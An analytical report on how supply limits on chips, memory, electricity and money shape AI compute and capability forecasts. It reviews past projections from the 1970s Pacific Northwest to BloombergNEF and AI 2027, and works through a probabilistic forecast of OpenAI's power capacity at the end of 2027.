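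Chips become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, so most of the decline in the price of an existing AI capability must have other causes, such as better algorithms, smaller models and lower profit margins. Much of the decline could therefore continue during a chip shortage. But it shows how quickly developers make an existing capability cheaper, not how quickly they reach a new one. Developers also need chips to run the experiments they use to find better algorithms, so the decline doesn't show that software would improve as fast with fewer chips.

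Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI chips by computing power, yet their best models are only months behind the American leaders. If a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American rival's research compute, and each company's compute grows fourfold a year, the Chinese developer's compute is 20 months behind. In the Whitfill model, its capability would also be 20 months behind if it had to discover every algorithm itself.

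If a follower can copy its rival's algorithms, only its smaller training run holds it back. With a γ of 0.454, its horizon is 2.8 times shorter, which is a lag of about six months if horizons double every four months, or 11 months if they double every seven. The model therefore predicts a lag of some months for a follower that learns from others. This prediction is little guide to a worldwide slowdown, in which the leaders would have nobody ahead of them to copy.

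### Capability and availability

A compute shortage may limit how many people can use the best models before it slows progress in the models themselves. When chips are scarce, a developer has to divide them between research and customers, and Anthropic has let its research compute grow much faster. New models can also need more compute per task. If a developer doubles its compute for customers but its new model needs five times as much per task, the developer can run only 40% as many tasks as before. The time horizon would then rise on schedule while most customers stayed on an older model.

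Memory can cause the same problem. To run a very large model efficiently, a developer needs groups of closely linked chips with enough high-bandwidth memory to hold it. When Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the largest models in wide use, Nesov argued that Nvidia's systems were about a year behind what models with trillions of parameters required. On this view, a company that relied on Nvidia could not offer a model as large as its rivals' until enough of the right systems arrived, however many chips it had in total.

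However, capacity for running models has grown faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The new capacity measure also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. A projection based on FLOP alone would therefore have understated how quickly AI use could expand.

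The rate at which costs fall then determines how long a new capability remains scarce. Suppose an AI first completes some task at a cost of $1,000, and most customers would pay $10. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, it reaches $10 in 1.8 years. If a shortage slowed the decline to fivefold a year, reaching $10 would take 2.9 years. The shortage would delay wide use by about a year even though the first success came on time.

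The 13-fold decline in costs is an average, and the actual decline slows over time. According to Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, as reported in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, costs fall by 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a score and by 32% a quarter two years later, equivalent to 75-fold and about 5-fold a year. Because most of the savings arrive early, a shortage in the first year after a breakthrough could delay wide use the most. Real customers save less than these figures suggest because they don't switch to the cheapest model every time a new one appears.

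High costs don't appear to explain the recent growth in time horizons. When Redwood Research counted only successes that cost less than a set fraction of a human's wages, horizons still doubled about every three months, even at strict limits. But AI may succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of a given length, in which case these results would understate the cost of typical work.

Limited access is weak evidence of a chip shortage, because developers also hold models back for safety. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Google first gave Argon to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders while it strengthened its safeguards. On October 13, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google was opening the model to everyone. A company's best internal models can be more capable than any it has released, even to a limited group.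 METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic was higher than the company's own mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. A forecaster who tracks only public releases could therefore mistake a delay in access for a slowdown in capability.

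## How accurate have projections with and without supply limits been?

Projections that ignored supply limits have been too high, in one case by a factor of more than a thousand, while those that included them have often set the limits too low. Few projections of AI compute can be checked yet, because most are for 2030 or later. In those few, and in an older case from the electricity industry, forecasters often wrongly assumed either that a past growth rate would continue or that an industry couldn't expand faster than it had before.

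### Seven percent a year in the Pacific Northwest

Electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown 7% a year for two decades, and forecasters in the late 1960s and early 1970s assumed this would continue. At that rate, demand doubles every ten years, so they predicted serious shortages by the 1980s. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency, began building five nuclear plants and financed them partly with municipal bonds.

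The energy shocks of the mid-1970s ended the trend, and demand fell far short of the forecasts. The agency completed only one of the five plants. In July 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds. The bonds lost nearly 90% of their value, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports, and some customers in the region still pay for reactors that never produced power.

A small change in demand growth has a large effect over the time it takes to build a power plant. If annual growth had fallen from 7% to 2%, demand after ten years would have been 38% below the forecast.

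Adding supply limits would not have corrected this error. With demand set far too high, supply would have looked like the binding limit, and the projection would have shown buyers for all the power the agency could produce. A projection of AI compute has the same weakness if it assumes strong demand and models only chips and electricity.

Forecasts that are too low also cause harm. During a heat wave in August 2020, electricity demand in California exceeded planning targets, and nearly half a million people lost power over two days.

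### Early warnings about training compute

In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than elevenfold a year. Its researchers had fitted the trend to only 15 systems. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years with existing types of hardware.

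The largest system in OpenAI's data, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Five more years of growth at the same pace would have produced a training run of about 3.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2023. GPT-4, released that year, used about 1/1,600 of that.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how soon the growth in training compute would become unaffordable. Computing was getting cheaper much more slowly than training runs were growing, so the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. If the US government were willing to spend 1% of the country's annual output on a single run, as it had on the Manhattan Project, the limit would be $200 billion. That is 4.3 tenfold increases from the cost of AlphaGo Zero, about $10 million, so the trend could last another five to six years.

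A private company with a $20 billion spending limit, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, would reach that limit in about four years. Specialized chips that made computing 1,000 times cheaper would add three to four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, depending on who paid and how quickly computing became cheaper.

Lohn and Musser (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *AI and Compute*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. They expected the compute trend to break within two to three years at the latest. At cloud prices, a training run on the trend line would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the second date would move back by only 11 months. On chip supply,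 they calculated that by the end of 2025 a single run would need every data center GPU for three years.

Both analyses were right that such growth could not last, but the trend had already ended by the time they appeared. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, plotted newer training runs on OpenAI's chart and found that the trend had stopped at about the time OpenAI published it. In 2022 Epoch AI used a larger sample and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the start of deep learning, so OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time may never have described the field well.

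Lohn and Musser were also right about chips, even though they greatly overestimated the supply. They estimated that about 28 million Nvidia GPUs went into data centers each year, but a later industry count for 2023 was 3.76 million. That error, more than sevenfold, is just under three doublings. Because the trend doubled every 3.4 months, correcting the error would change their date by only about ten months. When growth is this fast, even a poor estimate of the supply limit gives a fairly good estimate of when growth must slow.

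But neither analysis could predict how fast compute would grow afterward. Lohn and Musser expected it to keep growing, but thought AI progress would have to come less from added compute and more from better algorithms and more specialized applications. They advised the government to focus more on attracting and training researchers. Yet training compute for the largest models kept growing four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 had in 2020.

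Spending limits rose too. Carey's limit on spending by a single private company was about $20 billion, while the five largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026, or about $160 billion each. That money pays for far more than one training run, but the increase shows that a company's current budget is a poor guide to what it will spend once a technology starts to earn money.

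### The London Economics chip test

The consultancy London Economics used chip supply to test whether forecasts of US electricity demand were believable. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) was commissioned work for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental advocacy group. The firm warned that utilities might build power plants and gas pipelines for data centers that never open, leaving other customers with the bill. Its test has four steps:

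1. Add up the data center forecasts of grid operators and utilities covering 77% of the US market, using the low forecast where there is a choice. Demand rises by 57 gigawatts from 2025 through 2030.
2. Estimate the power needed per AI chip, including cooling, storage and networking. This starts at just over 1,500 watts in 2025 and rises by 3% a year.
3. Divide the added demand by the power per chip. The United States would need an average of 5.8 million new chips a year.
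4. Compare this with world production. The firm started with 3.85 million chips in 2023 and assumed growth of 19% in 2024, 11% in 2025, 10% a year from 2026 to 2028, and 7.6% a year after that, reaching 7.9 million chips in 2030.

Six years of this production would be enough for 63 gigawatts of data centers worldwide. The United States would therefore need 90% of those chips, although it was buying less than half of the world's supply. London Economics International concluded that developers were requesting power for more data centers than they planned to build.

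The fourth step is the weak point because the firm took its growth rates from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, such as total sales and factory capacity. AI chips used only a small part of that capacity, so their production could grow much faster than the industry by taking wafers from other products. The firm considered its growth assumptions generous, and its press release, *LEI finds headline US data center energy demand could not be supported* (London Economics International, 2025), described the expansion as "rapid but realistic".

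The 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing power of AI chips sold includes improvements in speed, so it can't be compared with growth in the number of chips. But Epoch AI also publishes estimates of the number of chips sold and their rated power. The table compares the firm's assumptions for 2025 with growth in Nvidia's and AMD's sales between the first three quarters of 2024 and the same period of 2025.

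| | Assumed growth in 2025 | Estimated growth, Nvidia and AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 11% | 22% |
| Power per chip | 3% | 57% |
| Total power of chips sold | 14% | 92% |

The number of chips grew twice as fast as the firm assumed, but its larger error was in power per chip. It assumed chips would stay the same size, while Nvidia moved from the 700-watt H100 to new models that use 1,200 to 1,400 watts. Total power is the best comparison because it doesn't depend on what counts as one chip. If Google, Amazon and Huawei are included, the number of chips rose 29% and total power roughly doubled.

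The firm's figure of about 4.6 million chips for 2024 is close to Epoch AI's 4.3 million for Nvidia and AMD because two errors happened to cancel out. The firm's starting figure for Nvidia was nearly three times Epoch AI's count of 1.3 million for 2023, probably because it included smaller data center GPUs that Epoch AI leaves out. The firm then assumed growth of 19% in 2024, but sales of the chips Epoch AI counts almost tripled.

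Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of these estimates an uncertainty range of about a factor of two from bottom to top, but the 90% figure is still too high. The firm allowed about 2 watts at the data center per watt of chip power. At that ratio, the chips that all five companies sold in the first nine months of 2025 would need about 11 gigawatts. If sales didn't grow from that rate, six years of production would supply about 90 gigawatts of chips instead of 63, and the United States would need 64% of them. Epoch AI allows 2.5 watts per watt of chip power, which would raise the supply to 110 gigawatts and lower the US share to 52%.

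The firm's conclusion could still be right for other reasons, since developers file duplicate requests and some utility forecasts are probably too high. But chip supply is weak evidence for that conclusion. Utility Dive was still citing the 90% finding in December 2025, when sales had already made it out of date.

### Forecasts of US data center power

Forecasters who tracked data centers directly also underestimated growth in 2025. In June of that year, 451 Research, part of S&P Global, forecast that US data centers would need 58 gigawatts by December. The actual figure was about 64.4 gigawatts, up 25% from about 51.5 a year earlier. That total was 11% above the forecast, but the increase over the year was nearly 13 gigawatts, about twice the 6.5 that the forecast implied.

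The research firm BloombergNEF also forecast too low. Utility Dive reports that installed capacity passed 47 gigawatts at the end of 2025, 16% above the firm's forecast. Texas had 8.9 gigawatts, compared with a forecast of 7.4.

451 Research and BloombergNEF report actual totals for 2025 that differ by about 17 gigawatts, more than either firm's forecasting error, partly because they measure different things. 451 Research's figure covers power supplied by the grid and includes cryptocurrency mining. Its forecast of 58 gigawatts was too low by its own measure but would have been far too high by BloombergNEF's. Forecasters should therefore judge a projection by the measure its author used.

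BloombergNEF has since raised its long-term forecast sharply. James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*, traces the changes:

| Date of forecast | US data center capacity in 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 78 gigawatts | |
| December 2025 | 106 gigawatts | +36% |
| July 2026 | 194 gigawatts | +83% |

The forecast for 2035 rose about 2.5-fold in 15 months, and most of the increase came in the last seven. When BloombergNEF published the 106-gigawatt figure, Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025) described it as conservative compared with estimates from Goldman Sachs, BCG and McKinsey.

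The only supply limit in the latest forecast is on energy. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) presents a base case that reflects energy constraints and a separate scenario based on expected sales of AI chips. In the chip scenario, the United States adds 207 gigawatts by 2033 if nothing else limits growth. That is 63 gigawatts more than in the base case, so BloombergNEF expects electricity to limit growth before chips do. The chip scenario also gives the United States 64% of the world's added capacity, while London Economics treated a share of less than half as realistic.

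BloombergNEF attributes most of the increase to 101 gigawatts of newly announced projects, so looser energy limits were not the main cause. The December increase also came mainly from new early-stage projects, according to Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025). The forecast is therefore partly a discounted count of announced projects, and it will rise and fall with announcements.

Companies that have never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, with a combined capacity of 87 gigawatts. Developers other than the four largest cloud companies account for 138 of the 194 gigawatts announced, and they take an average of 8.4 years from planning to completion. A project they began planning in 2026 would normally open in late 2034, so a modest delay could push it past the end of the forecast.

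The energy limit also depends on new gas plants. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 gigawatts of data centers in one year. At that pace, the grid could add 100 gigawatts by 2035, but the forecast requires about 147. On-site gas plants would have to supply most of the other 47. If developers can't build them, the latest forecast could be too high, even though the earlier ones look too low.

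Other forecasters have also raised their estimates. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) notes that recent estimates exceed the largest ones from a year earlier. Published estimates for 2030 still differ by up to about 100 gigawatts. S&P's estimate of more than 180 gigawatts is over 50% higher than BloombergNEF's 118.

### The pace of AI 2027

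In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project found that events had moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in its April 2025 scenario, AI 2027, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would happen three to ten months late. The group calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, an AI able to replace a company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027.

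The forecasters thought their description of early 2026, in which AI automates much of coding, was especially accurate. Their description of mid-2026 was less accurate, because they had imagined China's government merging the country's AI projects, which had not happened. Their largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI.

This is a good result for such a detailed scenario, but the group graded itself. It has also lowered its starting estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025, and this revision accounts for part of the apparent shortfall.

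The grade provides little evidence about supply limits. It combines many kinds of prediction, and the latest round left out the scenario's compute predictions for late 2025 because they were old. A pace below 100% also doesn't show that a chip shortage caused the delay.

The group's later model moved a similar milestone from January 2027 to December 2031. Progress since then has been closer to the original scenario than a five-year delay would suggest. In the 2026 update, one of the forecasters gave a 60% chance that the milestone would arrive by January 2030, assuming that only technical difficulty slowed AI down. The correction may have been too large, but neither date has been proved right because the milestone has not arrived.

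### Which way do the errors run?

| Projection | Limits assumed | Prediction | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest utilities, around 1970 | None on demand | Demand grows 7% a year | Much too high |
| Brockman, 2018 | None for five years | Training compute doubles every 3.4 months | About 1,600 times too high by 2023 |
| Carey, 2018 | Spending | The trend ends within 3.5 to 10 years | Correct, but it had already ended |
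| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Cost, chips and networking | The trend breaks by about 2025, and progress relies less on compute | Correct on the trend, but compute kept growing 4- to 5-fold a year |
| Epoch AI's study of 2030, 2024 | Power, chips, data and latency | A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is feasible by 2030 | Due in 2030 |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Weaker limits on compute than in the group's later model | Rapid automation of AI research | 70% to 90% of the predicted pace |
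| 451 Research, June 2025 | Unclear | 58 gigawatts in the US at the end of 2025 | 64.4 gigawatts |
| London Economics International, July 2025 | World chip production | Total power of AI chips sold grows 14% in 2025 | About 92% for Nvidia and AMD |
| BloombergNEF, for 2025 | Projects likely to open | About 41 gigawatts in the US at the end of 2025 | 47 gigawatts |
| BloombergNEF, December 2025 | Projects likely to open | 106 gigawatts in the US in 2035 | Due in 2035, since raised to 194 |

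All three numerical forecasts for 2025 were too low. Three independent forecasts, each equally likely to be too high or too low, would all be too low one time in eight. These three were not independent, because the same surge in AI investment caused every miss, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. They also cover only one year.

Revisions are weaker evidence of a forecast's accuracy than outcomes are. BloombergNEF raised its forecast twice, which suggests that it was slow to allow for growth, but two revisions would both be upward a quarter of the time by chance. Other firms raised their forecasts in response to many of the same project announcements. If developers cancel a large share of those projects, all the forecasts could fall.

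A projection's wording also affects how often it looks right. Carey predicted only that a trend would end within a certain period, so an early end counted as a success. An estimate of what is feasible, such as Epoch AI's for 2030, isn't proved too high if nobody tries to reach it. A forecast of a specific quantity can miss in either direction, which makes it a better test of bias.

The ten rows above are not a random sample, so the share of them that were too high or too low is not a reliable error rate. The Washington default is famous because it was a disaster, while few people remember the demand forecasts that turned out well.

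Forecasters have incentives to project both high and low demand. The group that commissioned the London Economics International report had reason to welcome a finding that demand was exaggerated. As the firm points out, utilities earn more when they build more, so they have little reason to question requests from data centers. Knowing who paid for a forecast helps a reader decide which assumptions to check, but it doesn't show how large the error is.

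Recent misses are therefore a reason to check whether a supply limit is too strict, but not to raise every forecast by the size of the last error. Someone reviewing electricity forecasts in the Pacific Northwest around 1970 would have seen 20 years of steady growth, and would probably have found that the cautious forecasts had been too low.

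## How should a forecaster turn such a projection into probabilities and advice?

A capacity-constrained projection is usually a single number or a range, but people who have to act on it need to know how likely each outcome is. A forecaster can work this out in five steps:

1. Identify what kind of number it is (need, a plan, a ceiling, a constrained projection or an expected outcome), along with its unit and date.
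2. List the limits that it already includes, so as not to subtract them again.
3. Estimate the chance that each remaining limit binds by that date, and how much capacity it would remove.
4. Combine the cases into a mean and a range.
5. Name in advance the observations that would change the forecast, and say by how much.

OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2027 is a good worked example, because the company has disclosed its past capacity and told investors roughly what it plans to have.

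### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that these figures count only the power for computing equipment. If they also include cooling and other building loads, the computing equipment's power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. The figures probably leave out the servers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. A forecast for 2027 has to use the same definition, or a change in what is counted will look like growth.

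FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* (2026) forecasts only 2.2 gigawatts for the end of 2027. The figure comes mainly from adding up the sites in Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, that could open in time. But OpenAI already had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, rented from cloud companies such as Microsoft and CoreWeave. FutureSearch lists as an uncertainty whether rented capacity should be counted, and this matters far more to the forecast than any construction delay.

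Much larger figures are also in circulation, but none of them is an estimate of what will be operating at the end of 2027. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts by the end of April 2026. Earlier that month, OpenAI told investors in a memo that it had identified over 8 gigawatts and was planning for 30 by 2030. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that a source put another 14 gigawatts within sight. Gardizy (2025) reported that Altman had floated 250 gigawatts by 2033 inside the company.

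The most relevant figure is OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which Epoch AI illustrates with 12 gigawatts at the end of the year. Reaching that from 1.9 gigawatts would take growth of 2.5-fold a year. If capacity kept tripling each year, it would reach 17 gigawatts (1.9 × 3 × 3), but this extrapolates from three data points and assumes unlimited supply. OpenAI's forecast is a better starting point. It also fits the 2030 target of 30 gigawatts, since getting there from 12 in three years means adding 6 a year, about as much as OpenAI would add in 2027.

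### Does the plan already allow for delay?

Outside forecasters cited by Epoch AI expect OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, so the example assumes 5.5. OpenAI's spending supports this estimate. The company paid about $16.3 billion for compute in 2025, or about $13 billion per gigawatt, since its capacity averaged roughly 1.25 gigawatts that year. At that rate, the $50 billion it committed to spend in 2026 would pay for an average of 3.8 gigawatts, which implies about 5.8 at the end of the year if capacity grew steadily. If the price per gigawatt rose 15%, year-end capacity would be about 4.8 gigawatts.

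The plan requires adding 6.5 gigawatts in 2027 to the existing 5.5. Data centers often open late, but a forecaster who lowers the projection for delays has to check whether OpenAI already allowed for them.

Epoch AI's report that OpenAI foresaw low double-digit gigawatts "in 2027" is more plausible than Quartz's (2026) report that it foresaw them "within a year" of April 2026. Quartz's timeline would leave about eight months to spare before the forecast date, but OpenAI would have to add most of the 6.5 gigawatts in the first four months of 2027.

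However, OpenAI's plan probably includes little allowance for delay. A company that expected delays would sign for more capacity than it planned to have running. In April, OpenAI had contracts for 10 gigawatts and needed 12. If those contracts didn't include the 1.9 gigawatts already running, its total was about equal to what it needed. OpenAI has signed more since, but not all of it will arrive in time. For example, ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* reports that a 457-megawatt deal starts in the first half of 2027 and reaches full size only by early 2028. OpenAI also wrote the memo to convince investors that it was ahead of Anthropic, so it had little reason to choose a cautious figure.

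### How much could slip?

The table divides the possibilities into three cases, with illustrative probabilities.

| Case | Chance | Added in 2027 | Total at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything opens on time | 40% | 6.5 GW | 12.0 GW |
| A third of the addition slips into 2028 | 40% | 4.3 GW | 9.8 GW |
| Half of the addition slips into 2028 | 20% | 3.25 GW | 8.75 GW |

The mean is 0.4 × 12 + 0.4 × 9.8 + 0.2 × 8.75, or about 10.5 gigawatts. If the forecaster sees a one-in-four chance that the plan already allows for delay, and uses 12 gigawatts in that case, the mean rises to 10.9 gigawatts.

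These probabilities imply that 23% of the addition is late on average, slightly less than the quarter to a third typical of the industry. Goldman Sachs is more pessimistic, estimating that only half of planned data center capacity may open in the near term, according to The Week. Applying that share to OpenAI's addition would give 8.75 gigawatts. But it may be too low for OpenAI, because first-time developers are building almost half of the US pipeline and OpenAI relies more on established partners such as Oracle.

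Deducting more for the memory shortage would probably count it twice. Memory was already scarce when OpenAI described its plan to investors in April, and the three cases cover late chips as well as late buildings. Deducting more would make sense only if the shortage had become much worse than OpenAI expected.

Politics is a newer risk. In November 2026, Democrats who had promised to pause new data center permits won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centres*. Goldman Sachs estimates that about 45% of planned US data center growth is in states where the elections may lead to new restrictions, Veja's *A ressaca eleitoral que ameaça os planos bilionários da OpenAI* reports. However, the governors take office in January, and most buildings that will open by December 2027 should already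 have their permits, so a pause would mainly reduce capacity in 2028 and later. The more immediate risk is ERCOT's pause on powering up large data centers in Texas.

The same check on dates applies to news about single sites. Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt Stargate campus in New Mexico, still needs a gas supply and an air permit. Asianet Newsable's *AI Data Center Delays Raise New Questions For ORCL, BE And APLD* reports that Oracle sent the campus's developer a notice in September that protects Oracle if the campus opens late, although Oracle says the notice doesn't by itself establish a delay. SemiAnalysis expects what appears to be the same site to open in 2029. The campus was originally due to open in 2028, so neither report should lower a forecast for the end of 2027.

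### From conditional to unconditional

The mean of 10.5 gigawatts is a conditional forecast, because it assumes that OpenAI will still want the capacity and be able to pay for it. Forecasts of AI capability often contain a similar condition. In its 2026 update, the AI Futures Project forecast when milestones would arrive if AI progressed as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had not allowed for them. The group thought a clearly conditional forecast would be more informative than a guess about how likely various slowdowns were.

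The 60% chance that one of its forecasters gives for an automated coder by January 2030 is therefore conditional. To make it unconditional, a reader has to add two estimates, the chance of a slowdown and the chance that the milestone arrives by then anyway:

unconditional chance = chance of no slowdown × 60% + chance of slowdown × chance of arrival despite it

If a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening and would cut the probability of reaching the milestone from 60% to 30%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 51%. Using only the first term would give 42%, which assumes that any slowdown rules out the milestone.

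This calculation treats a slowdown as equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly. Governments are probably more likely to intervene when progress is fast, which is also when the milestone would otherwise arrive early. Suppose a slowdown has a 45% chance of occurring when the milestone is on course to arrive by 2030, and half of those slowdowns delay it past that date. The probability of reaching the milestone by 2030 is then 0.6 × (1 − 0.45 × 0.5), or about 47%, even if the overall chance of a slowdown is still 30%.

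A chip shortage needs no such adjustment, because the AI Futures Model already includes trends in compute. The 60% also allows for possible errors in the model, because the forecaster lowered it from the model's 70%, which seemed too confident.

For OpenAI, the main condition is money. In early November its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the data-center expansion would go ahead despite the elections and the business had grown 70% in the third quarter, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's outlook for the quarter. OpenAI also cut the target for its latest funding round from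 at least $30 billion to no more than $20 billion.

At $13 billion per gigawatt, growing from 5.5 to 12 gigawatts would cost about $114 billion in 2027. With revenue flat at $50 billion, OpenAI would be $64 billion short before paying salaries or other costs. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it could probably get through the year. Running 12 gigawatts for all of 2028 would cost about $156 billion, and if OpenAI doubted it could pay that much, it might postpone some of the capacity due in late 2027.

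If there is a 15% chance that OpenAI limits itself to 8 gigawatts for this reason, the mean falls to 0.85 × 10.5 + 0.15 × 8, or about 10.1 gigawatts.

The plan's wording adds more uncertainty than the starting point does. Assuming 5 or 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026 changes the 10.5 average by only about 0.1 in either direction, with the plan held at 12. But if "low double-digit" means 10, the average is 9.0, and if it means 14, 12.0. The next table assigns probabilities of 30% to 10, 50% to 12 and 20% to 14, and combines them with the delays and the 15% chance of a cutback.

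| OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2027 | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 8.0 |
| 25th percentile | 8.5 |
| Median | 9.8 |
| Mean | 10.0 |
| 75th percentile | 11.2 |
| 90th percentile | 12.0 |

On these assumptions, OpenAI has a 41% chance of reaching 10 gigawatts and a 24% chance of reaching 12. The forecast allows for more than 12 gigawatts only if OpenAI's plan was higher than that. A forecaster who thought OpenAI might beat its own plan would need to add a case for that.

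### Observations that would change the forecast

The most useful new evidence would be OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2026. If it falls short of the projection, the forecaster needs to enter the lower figure as the new starting point and also raise the probability of a miss in 2027, because a miss in one year makes a miss in the next more likely. The forecaster can decide in advance how much to raise it.

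Suppose OpenAI reports 4.5 gigawatts. The forecaster judges that a figure below 5 had a 10% chance if the 2027 capacity will arrive on time, a 30% chance if a third of it will slip, and a 60% chance if half will. Multiplying these by the original probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% gives 4%, 12% and 12%. Dividing each by their total, 28%, gives new probabilities of 14%, 43% and 43%. With 4.5 gigawatts as the starting point, the mean for the end of 2027 drops from 10.5 to 9.3 gigawatts. Changing only the starting point would have lowered it to about 10.2.

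Satellite images can provide earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that its sites in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, could together reach 1.5 gigawatts by 2027. In February 2026 Epoch AI saw no large-scale data center construction at Lordstown and expected the site to reach less than 0.3 gigawatts. To reach the combined total, Milam County would have to supply at least 1.2 gigawatts, nearly a fifth of everything OpenAI plans to add in 2027. If images in mid-2027 showed unfinished buildings there, forecasters should lower their probability that all the planned capacity opens on time to close to zero.

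A forecaster should also watch whether Texas resumes its approvals and whether OpenAI's revenue starts growing again. OpenAI's statements that it will press ahead are much weaker evidence, since it would probably say the same in either case.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Many projections come as a set of scenarios. McKinsey's *Powering AI* presents three for US data centers through 2035:

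| Scenario | AI adoption | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated momentum | Faster than current expectations, as chips and algorithms become more efficient | No supply chain shortages |
| Continued momentum | Roughly on today's path | Moderate bottlenecks |
| Constrained growth | Slower, partly because of regulation and public opposition | Limits on supply |

McKinsey gives no probabilities for its three scenarios, so a reader can't calculate an expected outcome or a percentile from them. Giving each scenario a one-third probability would be arbitrary, and so would treating the middle one as the most likely, since its position depends on which other two McKinsey chose. The scenarios also include different supply limits, so a forecaster who subtracted the same amount for shortages from all three would count some shortages twice.

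McKinsey expects data centers to need 121 gigawatts for computing equipment in 2030, and describes the path until then as "relatively certain" in every scenario. Other forecasters' estimates for 2030 differ by up to about 100 gigawatts, though partly because they measure different things. A forecaster who assigns probabilities to the three scenarios should therefore leave some probability for outcomes outside them, such as a collapse in AI investment before 2030.

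McKinsey expects growth to slow after 2030 in all three scenarios. In the continued momentum scenario, demand grows sevenfold by 2035. McKinsey's figures imply a starting point of about 37 gigawatts, so demand would reach about 260 gigawatts, and annual growth would slow from 27% to about 16%.

A range can also leave out the most important uncertainty. McKinsey estimates that the United States will need another 30 to 55 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030. It starts with 40 gigawatts of spare capacity and 100 that companies have committed to build, then subtracts 50 to 75 for retiring plants and 120 for growth in demand. The whole range comes from the retirements, because McKinsey uses a single figure for demand growth. If demand grew by 96 gigawatts instead of 120, the country would need only another 6 to 31 gigawatts.

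Bessasparis, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recommends that planners compare many scenarios and look for "least regrets" choices. If seven out of nine scenarios call for a new power plant, building it might be a safe choice. This is a good way to find plans that work under different conditions, but seven out of nine is not a 78% probability. The likelihood of each scenario still matters, because a planner could raise the count just by adding more high-growth scenarios.

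### Choosing a figure to plan for

Two people can accept the same probabilities and still need to plan for different amounts, because their mistakes have different costs. Suppose a supplier has to decide today how much capacity to prepare for OpenAI, and that being a gigawatt short costs three times as much as having a gigawatt too many. The supplier should keep adding capacity until the next unit is three times as likely to sit idle as to be needed. At that point the chance that it sits idle is 75%, so the supplier should plan for the 75th percentile. In general,

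percentile to plan for = cost of shortfall ÷ (cost of shortfall + cost of excess)

where both costs are per unit. With equal costs, the formula gives the median. If an excess were three times as costly as a shortfall, it would give the 25th percentile, or 8.5 gigawatts in the OpenAI forecast.

The table applies the three-to-one cost ratio to that forecast, with the cost of one excess gigawatt set at 1.

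| Capacity prepared | Average shortfall | Average excess | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 GW (mean) | 0.69 GW | 0.71 GW | 2.8 |
| 11.2 GW (75th percentile) | 0.33 GW | 1.52 GW | 2.5 |
| 12.0 GW (90th percentile) | 0.14 GW | 2.16 GW | 2.6 |
| 14.0 GW (highest case) | 0 | 4.02 GW | 4.0 |

Planning for the 75th percentile costs about 9% less than planning for the mean. The exact percentile matters little, because 11.2 and 12 gigawatts cost nearly the same. Preparing for the highest case costs about 60% more than the best choice.

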